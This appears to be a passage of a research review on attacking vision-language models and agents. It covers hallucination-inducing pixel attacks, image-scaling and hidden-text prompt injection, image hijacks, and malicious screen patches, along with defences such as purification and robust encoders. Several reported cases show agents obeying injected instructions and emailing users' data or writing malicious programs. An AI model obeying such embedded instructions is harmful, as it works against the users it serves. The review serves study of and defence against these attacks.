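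Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, noticed that descriptions became less closely related to the image after a sink. They attribute this to training on example answers written by GPT-4, which typically describe the picture first and then add general remarks, such as that a classroom has a modern atmosphere. On their account, the sink collects an incomplete summary of the image and the text so far, and the model then relies on that summary instead of the image itself.

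The timing alone doesn't show that sinks cause hallucination, since a sink could just mark where the general remarks begin. OPERA, a decoding method that penalises sinks while the model is writing, provides better evidence. It lowered the share of sentences with hallucinations from 58.1% to 43.7% on MiniGPT-4 and from 59.6% to 50.3% on LLaVA-1.5.

The attack tries to create more sinks, and it needs white-box access to a surrogate model:

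1. The surrogate describes the current image.
2. The software finds the token in the description whose internal representation is most similar to the average of the image and the prompt. This token becomes the intended sink.
3. The software changes the pixels slightly so that later tokens pay more attention to the intended sink, and so that the sink's representation moves closer to that average.
4. The process repeats with a new description.

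In one example, LLaVA-1.5 first described a man at a table with a bowl of cereal. After 18 steps, the attention sink had moved from the word "items" to a punctuation mark, and the model described a woman holding a box of cereal, details that nobody had chosen in advance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 check every sentence of the descriptions against detailed annotations of the images. They tested perturbation budgets of 2, 5 and 8, and also added random noise of the same size. The table gives the highest rate across the three budgets:

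| Sentences with hallucinations (%) | Original image | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 65.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.9 |

More than half of the sentences contained hallucinations before any attack. The attack beat random noise by five to six points on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, but by less than two on MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. Its effect is therefore fairly small, and on MiniGPT-4 and Shikra it is hard to distinguish from that of noise.

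The attack transferred unevenly between models. In the main transfer test, the largest increase was on Shikra, where images made on LLaVA-1.5 raised the rate by 10.9 points. Shikra and LLaVA-1.5 use the same CLIP encoder. Images made on InstructBLIP had no effect on LLaVA-1.5.

The attack increased the share of hallucinated words by 3.4% on GPT-4o mini and 5.3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, both closed models (these figures are apparently percentage points). The comparison with random noise covers only the open models, so these increases are weak evidence that manipulated attention carries over to closed ones. The experiments also used descriptions and general questions, so they don't show whether the attack makes a model misread a document.

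### Attacking the words a model is least sure of

He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*, aim at the model's uncertainty instead of its attention. Before each token, the model has a probability *p*(*w*) for every possible next token *w*. The entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

is low when one token is almost certain and high when several are about equally likely. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. With four equally likely tokens, it is 1.39.

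The Entropy-Guided Attack (EGA) starts from the caption a model gives to the original image. It selects the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, plus any that appear on a list of 100 words that earlier attacks often changed. It then alters pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 to make the model less certain about those tokens. The attacker needs the weights of the model or of a surrogate, and doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives.

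The test used 1,000 photographs for captions and 1,000 questions from TextVQA, a test of reading text in images. The table compares EGA with a standard PGD attack:

| Result (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions, PGD | 91.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Wrong captions, EGA | 94.8 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| Harmful captions, PGD | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Harmful captions, EGA | 34.9 | 30.2 | 38.6 |
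| TextVQA accuracy after PGD | 8.2 | 17.5 | 13.0 |
| TextVQA accuracy after EGA | 5.4 | 4.1 | 11.1 |

Judging by the relative losses that He, Tian and colleagues report, the three models' accuracy on TextVQA was about 84%, 85% and 58% without an attack. An attacker who has the models' weights can make them fail most questions about text in a picture with a fairly small change to the picture.

PGD causes nearly as many wrong captions as EGA but fewer harmful ones. In one case, a model described a person holding a spoon as someone being choked with a rope. The rates of harmful captions are approximate, because people who checked a sample agreed with only about three-quarters of the automatic judge's harmful labels.

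The evidence only partly supports the claim that a few uncertain tokens account for most of the vulnerability. Applying the method to every token produced just as many wrong captions as applying it only to the uncertain ones, and the harmful rate was only about five points lower. Targeting the uncertain tokens is enough to ruin a caption, but it gives an attacker little advantage over targeting all of them.

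A further experiment helps to explain why one wrong word can lead to many more. The team kept the beginning of an altered image's caption, replaced the image with the original, and had the model continue the caption. Harmful content became less frequent but stayed above its normal level, because the model was still predicting the rest from text that included the false words.

The attack is weaker on models other than the one used to make the image. CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches human ones, fell by 0.84 to 0.88 on that model but by only 0.33 to 0.42 on the other two. XTA, an existing transfer attack, caused drops of 0.73 to 0.81 on other models but produced almost no harmful content. All the reported targets are open models.

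### Searching for failures automatically

An attacker without access to a model's weights can try many inputs and keep the ones that make the model fail, a method software testers call fuzzing. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 2,170 questions about images. The program, which needs only black-box access, adds irrelevant text, complicated grammar or false claims of authority to the question. It can also insert distracting backgrounds, lower-quality copies of the image or additional pictures. Automatic judges check each answer for hallucination, and the search learns which changes cause the most hallucination.

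GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2% under fuzzing, and the rate for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 29.8% to 36.5%. In the standard test without fuzzing, GPT-5 had a rate of 26.0% and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 32.2%.

These overall rates combine very different failures. GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 14.5% of questions about whether an object was present, but on 85.5% of questions it should have declined to answer. The second figure fits the idea that models guess when they should decline to answer, but it provides little evidence about how well they read or see.

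The rise of six points is also uncertain. According to the published scores, the main measure found 90% of the hallucinations identified by human raters, but only about 55% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. Zhou and colleagues note that it tends to penalise long answers, and longer prompts often lead to longer answers. Fuzzing made the average prompt about 17 times as long, so part of the increase may come from the measure. The reported totals also don't separate changes to the image from changes to the text, so a text-only test might have found many of the same failures.

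### Making a model report a particular falsehood

Mirage in the Eyes, EGA and the fuzzing program all reward errors in general rather than a specific error. That may be enough to make a system unreliable, but an attacker who wants to change the amount of a payment needs the model to misread it in a particular way.

Attackers who have a model's weights can make it give a short answer of their choice, as the manipulation attack VMA did with open models. M-Attack has made closed models falsely describe a subject the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues also tried targeted transfer attacks, but GPT-4o still correctly answered 97.7% of the questions about objects and 93.1% of those about attributes such as colour. They counted correct answers, so the few errors may not be the ones the attack aimed for.

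None of these experiments shows a closed model misreading a page image as a specific number or sentence chosen by an attacker. Liu and Ming got commercial services to accept false text of their choosing from PDFs, but they did it by making the files' stored text differ from the visible page.

The invoice example suggests a simpler method that needs no gradients. Someone who controls the document could print one total, arrange the other figures to imply a different one, and blur the digit that differs. The context would have to make the false total likely, which limits the choice but also makes the error hard to notice. The results on blur and misleading documents make this plausible for open models. It would be easy to test closed models directly by giving them sharp and blurred versions of the same invoice.

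## Can a picture or a document give a model orders?

A model can follow orders placed in a picture or document, but how often it does depends on the model and on how the attacker delivers them. In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the user is innocent, and an attacker has put the order in material the user gives the model.

Conventional software keeps code separate from data, so a sentence in a spreadsheet cell doesn't run as a command. Language models have no such clear separation, as Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) explains. A vision-language model processes the user's request and the contents of a picture as one sequence. Developers train models to treat web pages and files as information, but a model still has to infer from context whose instructions to follow.

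An attacker can write an instruction as words in a picture, hide it in a PDF so that it doesn't appear on the page, or encode it in a pattern of pixel values that contains no words.

### Words that people overlook

The simplest method is small or faint writing. A person can easily miss a line of pale grey type on a white poster, but a model may read it. Shrinking the picture can stop the attack by making the writing illegible to the model, as it stopped jailbreaks written in very small type.

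An attacker can put invisible instructions in a document. Android Authority mentions job applicants who put white text in the header of a CV to tell any AI filter that they are the perfect candidate. In a PDF, the trick can work only on services that pass the stored text to the model, because the page image shows just an empty margin. However, a filter that checks only the extracted text won't find an instruction inside a scanned picture.

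Liu and Ming got commercial services to accept false claims hidden in PDFs, but a model that accepts a false claim may not obey a hidden order. For example, it may accept a false statement in a CV but refuse to follow an instruction in the same CV to send an email.

### Text that appears when a service shrinks the picture

A picture can also change between the user's screen and the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once a service shrinks them.

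When a service shrinks a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000, each pixel in the small copy represents 16 pixels of the original. If the service averages all 16, the small copy looks like the original seen from further away. But some resampling methods give certain pixels much more weight than others. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel and discards the other 15. An attacker can change mainly the heavily weighted pixels, which alters the small copy much more than the original. A related effect, called aliasing, makes a finely striped shirt show false patterns on television.

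The attack has to match the service's resampling method, which the Trail of Bits team identified from the way each service handled test patterns. In the team's most serious demonstration, a user uploaded a picture to the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The tool had no preview, so the user couldn't see the shrunken copy. The model followed the instruction in that copy and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Zapier's default configuration approved every action without asking the user.

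The team also demonstrated the attack on:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product from another company

Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a user who checked it would have seen the harmless version.

Trail of Bits published demonstrations without success rates, and its report includes no response from Google or Genspark. The team says the problem extends far beyond these products. Anthropic and OpenAI also shrink large images, but whether the attack works on their services depends on how they shrink them.

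Image scaling hides the instruction from the user, but the model receives ordinary readable words, so reading text more accurately would not help it resist the attack. The model has to recognise that the words are part of the picture and not a request from the user.

### Image hijacks contain no readable instruction

An attacker with a model's weights doesn't need words. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, used projected gradient descent to make one image control a model's answers to many different requests. Their search minimises

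Σ *L*( *M*(*x*, *c*), *B*(*c*) )

where *x* is the image, *c* is a user's request, *M*(*x*, *c*) is the model's prediction and *B*(*c*) is the answer the attacker wants. The loss *L* is large when the model considers that answer unlikely. The sum runs over a large collection of requests, so the image has to work whatever the user asks.

One image made LLaVA repeat a fixed sentence that sent the user to a malicious website. Another made it write a command to email the user's request to the attacker. A third was a jailbreak. The following results are for requests that the search had not used:

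| Success rate (%) | Fixed sentence | Email command | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, ε = 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Image, ε = 4 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Image, ε = 8 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| Image, ε = 16 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| Image, no limit | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Optimised text | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

The email command is the most impressive result because the model had to copy a different request into the command each time. Text did much worse than images at the first two tasks, but the comparison may be unfair. Bailey and colleagues optimised 32 tokens of text and say that an image takes up the same number in LLaVA. However, their encoder uses 14-pixel patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels should produce 256 tokens.

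The team also tried to alter an image so that it had the same effect as a written prompt claiming that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. With no limit on the perturbation, the model answered 85% of 20 questions as if the tower were in Rome, for example by naming the Tiber as the river beside it. At ε = 16, the rate was only 10%, so the paper's claim of success rates above 80% with small perturbations doesn't hold for this attack.

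None of the images worked on a model they hadn't been optimised on. An image optimised on two models at once succeeded 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on a third. M-Attack's images do transfer to closed models, so an attacker could try using a picture of a written order as the target. This would probably be difficult because an order needs exact words, and M-Attack usually loses the details.

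### How a misreading becomes an action

If a chatbot gives a false answer, the user has a chance to notice before acting on it, but an agent acts by itself. Typically, the software takes a screenshot, the model writes the next step, and the software carries out that step as a click, a keystroke or a command. The software then takes another screenshot and repeats. Anyone who controls what the model writes therefore controls what the computer does.

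An agent with access to the user's bank account may pay the wrong amount if it misreads the invoice total of 43.00 as 48.00. An injected instruction can do more harm because the attacker chooses the action. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives the example of a fake promotional email with instructions for Gemini to collect details from the user's other emails and send them to an outside link. According to Anthropic, browser agents can also open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker could exploit.

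Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have ruled out a year earlier. If an attack's success rate falls from 8% to 2% while the damage from each success grows tenfold, the expected damage is still 2.5 times what it was.

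### Malicious image patches

In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Aichberger, Paren and colleagues applied gradient attacks to agents that use screenshots. The attacker controls only one picture on the screen, such as a desktop background or a social media post, and alters it so that the model writes a complete malicious program, which the agent's software would then run.

This is harder than attacking a chatbot with a single image. Before the model receives a screenshot, a parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and text and adds written descriptions of them, and the software then resizes the screenshot. The team chose a region without boxes, checked that the changes didn't alter the parser's output, and accounted for the resizing during the search. The altered region covered about a seventh of the screen.

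The agents ran in a Windows test environment and used Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model. One target program caused a memory overflow, and the other opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the program exactly.

A patch made for one task and one screen always worked on that pair and often with other tasks, but never on a different screen. The researchers then optimised each patch on 12 tasks and 12 screens together. The ranges below cover both programs and, except in the last row, both the desktop and social media settings. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, while at temperature 1 it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

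| Success rate (%) | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks and screens | 100 | 75–90 |
| New tasks and screens, different screen parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |
| New social media screens, reached after several steps | 42–67 | 38–45 |

The patches are therefore fairly robust to changes around the model, but they don't work when the model itself changes. One patch optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked at least nine times out of ten on each. It failed on a fourth version, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction training, although one of the three was the same model with that training.

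Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but the experiment gives no evidence that the rate is above zero for a closed model. The danger is more realistic for an agent built on a popular open model, though the tests assumed that no icon covered the patch on the desktop and that the altered post was the first in the feed.

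### VPI-Bench uses plain words

Attackers can avoid the transfer problem by using text that any capable model can read. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. In each case, a user gives the agent a harmless task, and the page displays an attacker's instruction, such as to find a file of bank details and copy them into a form. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three sites and as a message on the other two. The test assumes that nobody is watching, because a person would easily notice the instruction.

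Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had completed the malicious task. Their verdicts matched human labels 95% of the time. The agents in the first two rows had access to the whole computer, while the others were limited to a browser.

| Success rate (%) | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messaging | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
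| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 73.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

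The browser agents also read the page's HTML code, which contains the same instruction, so their results don't measure visual injection alone. DeepSeek-V3, which only reads text, must have got the instruction from the code, and the attack still succeeded 75% to 83% of the time on the three websites. The Claude agents with access to the whole computer relied on screenshots, so their results are better evidence about attacks through pictures.

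Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates on the computer agents partly to Anthropic's extra protections. That may be right for the pop-ups, but on the messaging service Claude 3.7 did worse with computer access than in the browser. The computer and browser agents also faced different test cases. The abstract's figure of 51% for computer agents comes from the messaging service, where the percentages are consistent with a test of only 13 cases, each run three times.

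An agent is more likely to follow an injected instruction that resembles its task. When the user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to emails, it attempted the malicious task 96.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending a message, so sending another may not seem out of place. This could also explain why Claude 3.5 recognised about two-thirds of the attacks on the BBC site, where its task was to summarise the news, but fewer than 16% of those in emails.

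### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 show much lower attack success rates. With Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack on the model as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a success rate of 3.7% without the safeguards. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios.

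A separate test from the security company Gray Swan used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involved coding, tools and graphical interfaces:

| Model | Success rate after 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |

These figures combine text and graphical attacks, so a low total could hide a weakness to pictures. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports, no attack succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Testing only the coding environment would have missed this weakness, though images may not explain the whole gap, because the two environments differ in other ways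 too.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can put instructions on many pages and wait, but the risk grows more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% on the eighth attempt (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 79%). The measured rate was no higher than 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some situations probably resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly.

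Developers also count successes differently. Anthropic reports that an attacker program that adapted its methods succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. The program had 100 attempts per environment, but the percentages are shares of all the attacks the model encountered. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

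Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They won't necessarily resist visual attacks better, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's results with M-Attack showed.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Trail of Bits attacked real products, but it staged the attacks itself. The experiments with image hijacks, malicious patches and VPI-Bench took place in test environments. Android Authority's writer used text rather than a picture to attack his own computer, where he had set up an email account and fake files for the test. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that within hours of the release of OpenAI's Atlas browser, similar demonstrations used a few words in a Google Doc to change what the browser did.

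There seems to be no public, confirmed case of someone harming an unsuspecting user through visual prompt injection. Such a case could be hard to recognise, because the victim may see only a harmless picture, and the agent's logs might include the email it sent but not the reason it sent it. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and doesn't expect to eliminate it.

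## Which defences hold up?

No single defence protects against all four outcomes. Cleaning an image may remove the tiny pixel changes behind a false description, but it leaves written instructions legible, and a filter that catches those instructions won't detect the pixel changes. Developers can apply defences to the image, the encoder or the system around the model, each with different drawbacks.

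### Compressing or repainting the image

JPEG compression is the least compute-intensive way to clean an image. It discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which may include the attacker's perturbation.

Diffusion purification changes the image much more. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. The software first adds random noise to the uploaded image:

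*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x* + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · *n*

Here *x* is the uploaded image, *n* is the noise and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps *t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Ideally, the noise masks the perturbation, and the model replaces the lost detail with detail typical of such images.

Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on images made with M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. The first row repeats the results without a defence:

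| ASR (%), M-Attack → M-Attack-V2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 → 99 | 37 → 67 | 83 → 97 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 91 → 97 | 34 → 68 | 76 → 82 |
| Light purification (*t* = 25) | 43 → 72 | 10 → 20 | 32 → 56 |
| Strong purification (*t* = 75) | 4 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 5 → 8 |

JPEG compression barely helped, except against M-Attack-V2 on Gemini. Light purification helped more, but M-Attack-V2 still fooled GPT-4o nearly three-quarters of the time. Strong purification stopped nearly all the attacks. The few remaining successes may be mostly chance, since the much weaker AnyAttack scored 6%, 3% and 7% under the same conditions. All three models in these tests are now old, and the defences were not tested on the newer models in the paper, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

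The amount of noise that purification adds helps to explain these results. Under a widely used noise schedule, 25 steps add noise with a typical size of about 12 on the 0-to-255 scale, and 75 steps add about 31. M-Attack-V2 changes pixel values by about 10 on average, so light purification adds noise about as large as the perturbation, and strong purification adds noise about three times as large as the perturbation.

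Strong purification also removes much of the real detail, and Zhao and colleagues say it comes close to regenerating the image. They don't report how well the models described the cleaned images. A low attack success rate shows only that the model stopped describing the child with the cake. It could be describing the boat again or something else.

Strong purification is particularly risky for small text. In a shrunken scan, a 3 and an 8 may differ by only a few grey pixels. If the noise hides them, the diffusion model may draw a sharp but incorrect digit. That would be worse than a blurred digit, because neither the vision-language model nor a person looking at the cleaned page would have reason to doubt it. Strong purification therefore seems better suited to moderating photographs than to reading invoices. The M-Attack-V2 tests used photographs, so they don't show how often purification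 produces wrong digits.

### Training an encoder to resist small changes

Instead of cleaning each image, a developer can train the model on altered ones. Adversarial training solves

min_θ 𝔼 [ max_‖*δ*‖∞≤ε *L*(θ; *x* + *δ*, *q*, *y*) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, *x* is an image, *q* a question, *y* the correct answer and *L* the loss on that answer. The inner part plays the attacker and uses projected gradient descent to find the perturbation that does the most damage. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly anyway. Training is expensive because every step includes an attack.

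Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this idea to the image encoder alone. Their method, FARE, minimises

max_‖*δ*‖∞≤ε ‖φ(*x* + *δ*) − φ₀(*x*)‖²

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder and φ the new one. The new encoder has to give an altered image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. Because the embeddings stay similar, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. The extra training took only about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP itself had needed.

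Researchers tried to make LLaVA-1.5 output one of six exact texts, including a web link and a command to send an email. At ε = 4, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none with the FARE encoder. But the FARE encoder made LLaVA worse at reading text in images, lowering its TextVQA accuracy without an attack from 37.1% to 27.6%.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that targeted attacks on FARE, the new encoder from *Robust CLIP*, largely succeeded again at ε = 8. The claim in the *Robust CLIP* abstract that such attacks are "no longer possible" with this encoder was therefore too strong.

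Malik and colleagues argue that FARE can't become much more robust while its embeddings have to stay close to CLIP's. They used encoders trained adversarially from the start on huge collections of images and captions, and trained LLaVA-1.5 to work with them. The table shows results without an attack and under their strongest attack at ε = 8. The caption scores are CIDEr averaged over two sets of photographs.

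| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | TextVQA, no attack (%) | TextVQA, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 42.9 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| New encoder, same size as CLIP | 96.1 | 41.6 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| New encoder, larger | 100.0 | 44.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |

The larger encoder nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, although some of that improvement may come from its size. Under attack, captions keep less than half of their score, and the model correctly answers fewer than one in five questions about text. This is a large improvement on zero, but it wouldn't be enough for a system that reads bills from strangers.

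Further adversarial training helps only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on altered images with its ordinary CLIP encoder, the caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack was still zero. When they started with the robust encoder, the same training raised average accuracy on questions under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. The training worked better when they left the encoder unchanged and trained only the connector and the language model.

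Robust encoders don't fix ordinary hallucination. On POPE, a test with questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, LLaVA scored 86.4 with the original CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 84.8 with Malik and colleagues' best version.

Robust encoders also give only partial protection against jailbreaks. Schlarmann and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack with 40 harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 requests when the image was unaltered and 24 when it was altered at ε = 16. With FARE, the numbers were 13 and 15. FARE removed most of the effect of the altered image, but LLaVA still answered the requests it would have answered anyway. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. A robust encoder should also be able to read FigStep's large, clear letters, so it would still pass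 the request to the language model.

Only someone who controls the model can replace its encoder. Customers who use GPT or Claude through an interface have to rely on the developer or add their own checks.

### Asking the question in several ways

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, leave the image unchanged and vary the question. PDA stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation:

1. A language model that doesn't receive the image rewrites the user's question in five ways.
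2. It splits each version into three simpler questions. If the user asks whether a picture shows a T-shirt or jeans, one of these might ask which part of the body the clothing covers.
3. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions.
4. The language model combines each set of three answers into one, and the majority of the resulting five answers wins.

PDA needs no access to the model's weights, so customers can use it with closed models. But in one test on LLaVA-1.5-13B, it increased the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. A simpler version, which only rewrites the question and takes a vote, needed 5.5 seconds.

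On VQA-v2, a set of general questions about photographs, PDA raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 75.4%, with no loss on unaltered images. FARE reached 70.3% in the same test. But the attack seems to have been weak, because 44.5% is a high score for an undefended model whose weights the attacker has. Schlarmann and colleagues used the same budget, ε = 2, and reduced the same model's accuracy on VQA-v2 from 74.5% to 2.9%, although the two teams' questions and scoring may differ. JPEG compression alone, which hardly affected M-Attack, also raised accuracy in the PDA test to 68%.

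The results on closed models are hard to interpret too. Xu and colleagues used LLaVA to make altered images, then sent them to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. PDA raised accuracy on VQA-v2 by 6 to 10 points, but they give no scores for these models on unaltered images, so PDA may simply help models answer questions, even when the images haven't been attacked. On ImageNet-D, a test of recognising objects in unusual images, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62.5% to 75.8% without any attack.

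There is also reason to doubt that PDA would stop M-Attack, though the team didn't test PDA against it. M-Attack changes the image's embedding whatever the question is. If the encoder represents a boat as a child with a cake, the model will answer all 15 questions as if the image showed that child. The answers may agree with each other and still be wrong. PDA seems more promising against perturbations that depend on the exact wording of a question.

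### Extracting the text and filtering it

Developers already have filters for harmful typed text. To use one on an image, they can extract the words with text-recognition software and pass them to the filter. This should catch a FigStep request, because the extracted words are words a user could have typed.

The software has to read at least as well as the model. In Song and colleagues' experiments, PaddleOCR read a smaller share of the words in the degraded images than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did at 60 DPI, so a filter could miss words that the model can read. Having the model transcribe the page before it assesses the request avoids this problem. The software also has to read the same pixels that the model receives. If it reads the full-size image, it will miss an instruction that appears only when the service shrinks the image.

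Reading an image's text more accurately doesn't help when the meaning comes from an object. If a user uploads a photograph of a weapon and types, "How do I make this?", the filter receives only a harmless-looking question because the picture contains no words. The same problem applies to Azulay and colleagues' object replacements, where the scene suggests what the missing object is. Their visual cipher would give the filter a row of meaningless symbols.

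A developer could also filter a second vision-language model's description of the objects, but M-Attack could make that model describe something harmless. Checking the final answer, as Azulay and colleagues recommend, is more reliable against jailbreaks. It won't catch a false description, because "a child eating cake" is an acceptable answer.

Injected instructions, such as the restaurant's, need a different filter that recognises instructions to the assistant. Many legitimate documents contain instructions, such as "pay within 30 days", and a strict filter would block some of them. For agents, asking the user to approve each email or payment limits the damage when the filter fails.

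### Safety training with pictures

Developers can also include images among the examples that teach a model to refuse. Images of scenes and objects are probably the most important to include, since the open models in Li, Zhang and colleagues' study refused them less reliably than written requests.

The training also needs harmless examples. If most pictures come with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever there is a picture. Something similar may explain why some models refuse more harmless questions when a blank image is attached.

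A good experiment would give the same model safety training with and without visual examples, then compare how the two versions respond to harmful pictures and to innocent questions about sensitive pictures. Results on commercial models can't replace this comparison, because newer versions differ from older ones in many other ways. Safety training also can't correct a false description, since a picture misidentified as a child eating cake gives the model no grounds for refusal.

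### When the attacker knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. In other evaluations, a defence can look strong simply because the attacker didn't prepare for it.

Some defences are random, so an attack that works against one run may fail against the next. The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a perturbation that works on average:

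max_‖*δ*‖∞≤ε 𝔼ᵣ [ *L*( *M*(*T*ᵣ(*x* + *δ*), *q*), *y* ) ]

*T*ᵣ is the defence with random choices *r*, *M* is the model's prediction and *y* is the correct answer. At each step, the attacker runs the defence several times and averages the gradients, much as M-Attack-V2 averages over crops.

Diffusion purification shows why this kind of test is necessary. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) explain that purification looked hard to break because the gradient has to pass back through many denoising steps. The gradient can vanish or explode, the calculation needs a lot of memory, and the noise is different every time. These obstacles make an attack hard to find but don't rule one out. DiffAttack gets around part of the problem by also disrupting the denoising at intermediate steps.

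*ADBM* (2024) reports that even the adaptive tests of DiffPure, the purification method in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, had been too weak. Under a stronger attack, an image classifier protected by DiffPure correctly classified 45.8% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, compared with 90.5% without an attack. Adding more noise during purification made the classifier more robust but steadily lowered its accuracy on unaltered images.

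The purification test used M-Attack-V2 images that were not designed to survive purification, so the success rates of 6% to 8% apply to an attacker who hadn't prepared for it. An attacker who expected purification could place a public diffusion model in front of the CLIP surrogates and optimise the image through both, without needing access to GPT-4o. This would take much more computation, and it is unclear how well the result would transfer.

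Malik and colleagues tested a simpler random defence, adding noise to the image without removing it. On LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, this raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and hardly affected performance on unaltered images. The noise raised the average similarity between an altered image's embedding and the original's from 0.53 to 0.71. The benefit persisted under an EOT attack that covered the same range of noise, but they acknowledge that it doesn't extend to attackers with full white-box access who adapt to the defence. M-Attack's images may also tolerate noise better, because they have to work in many different crops.

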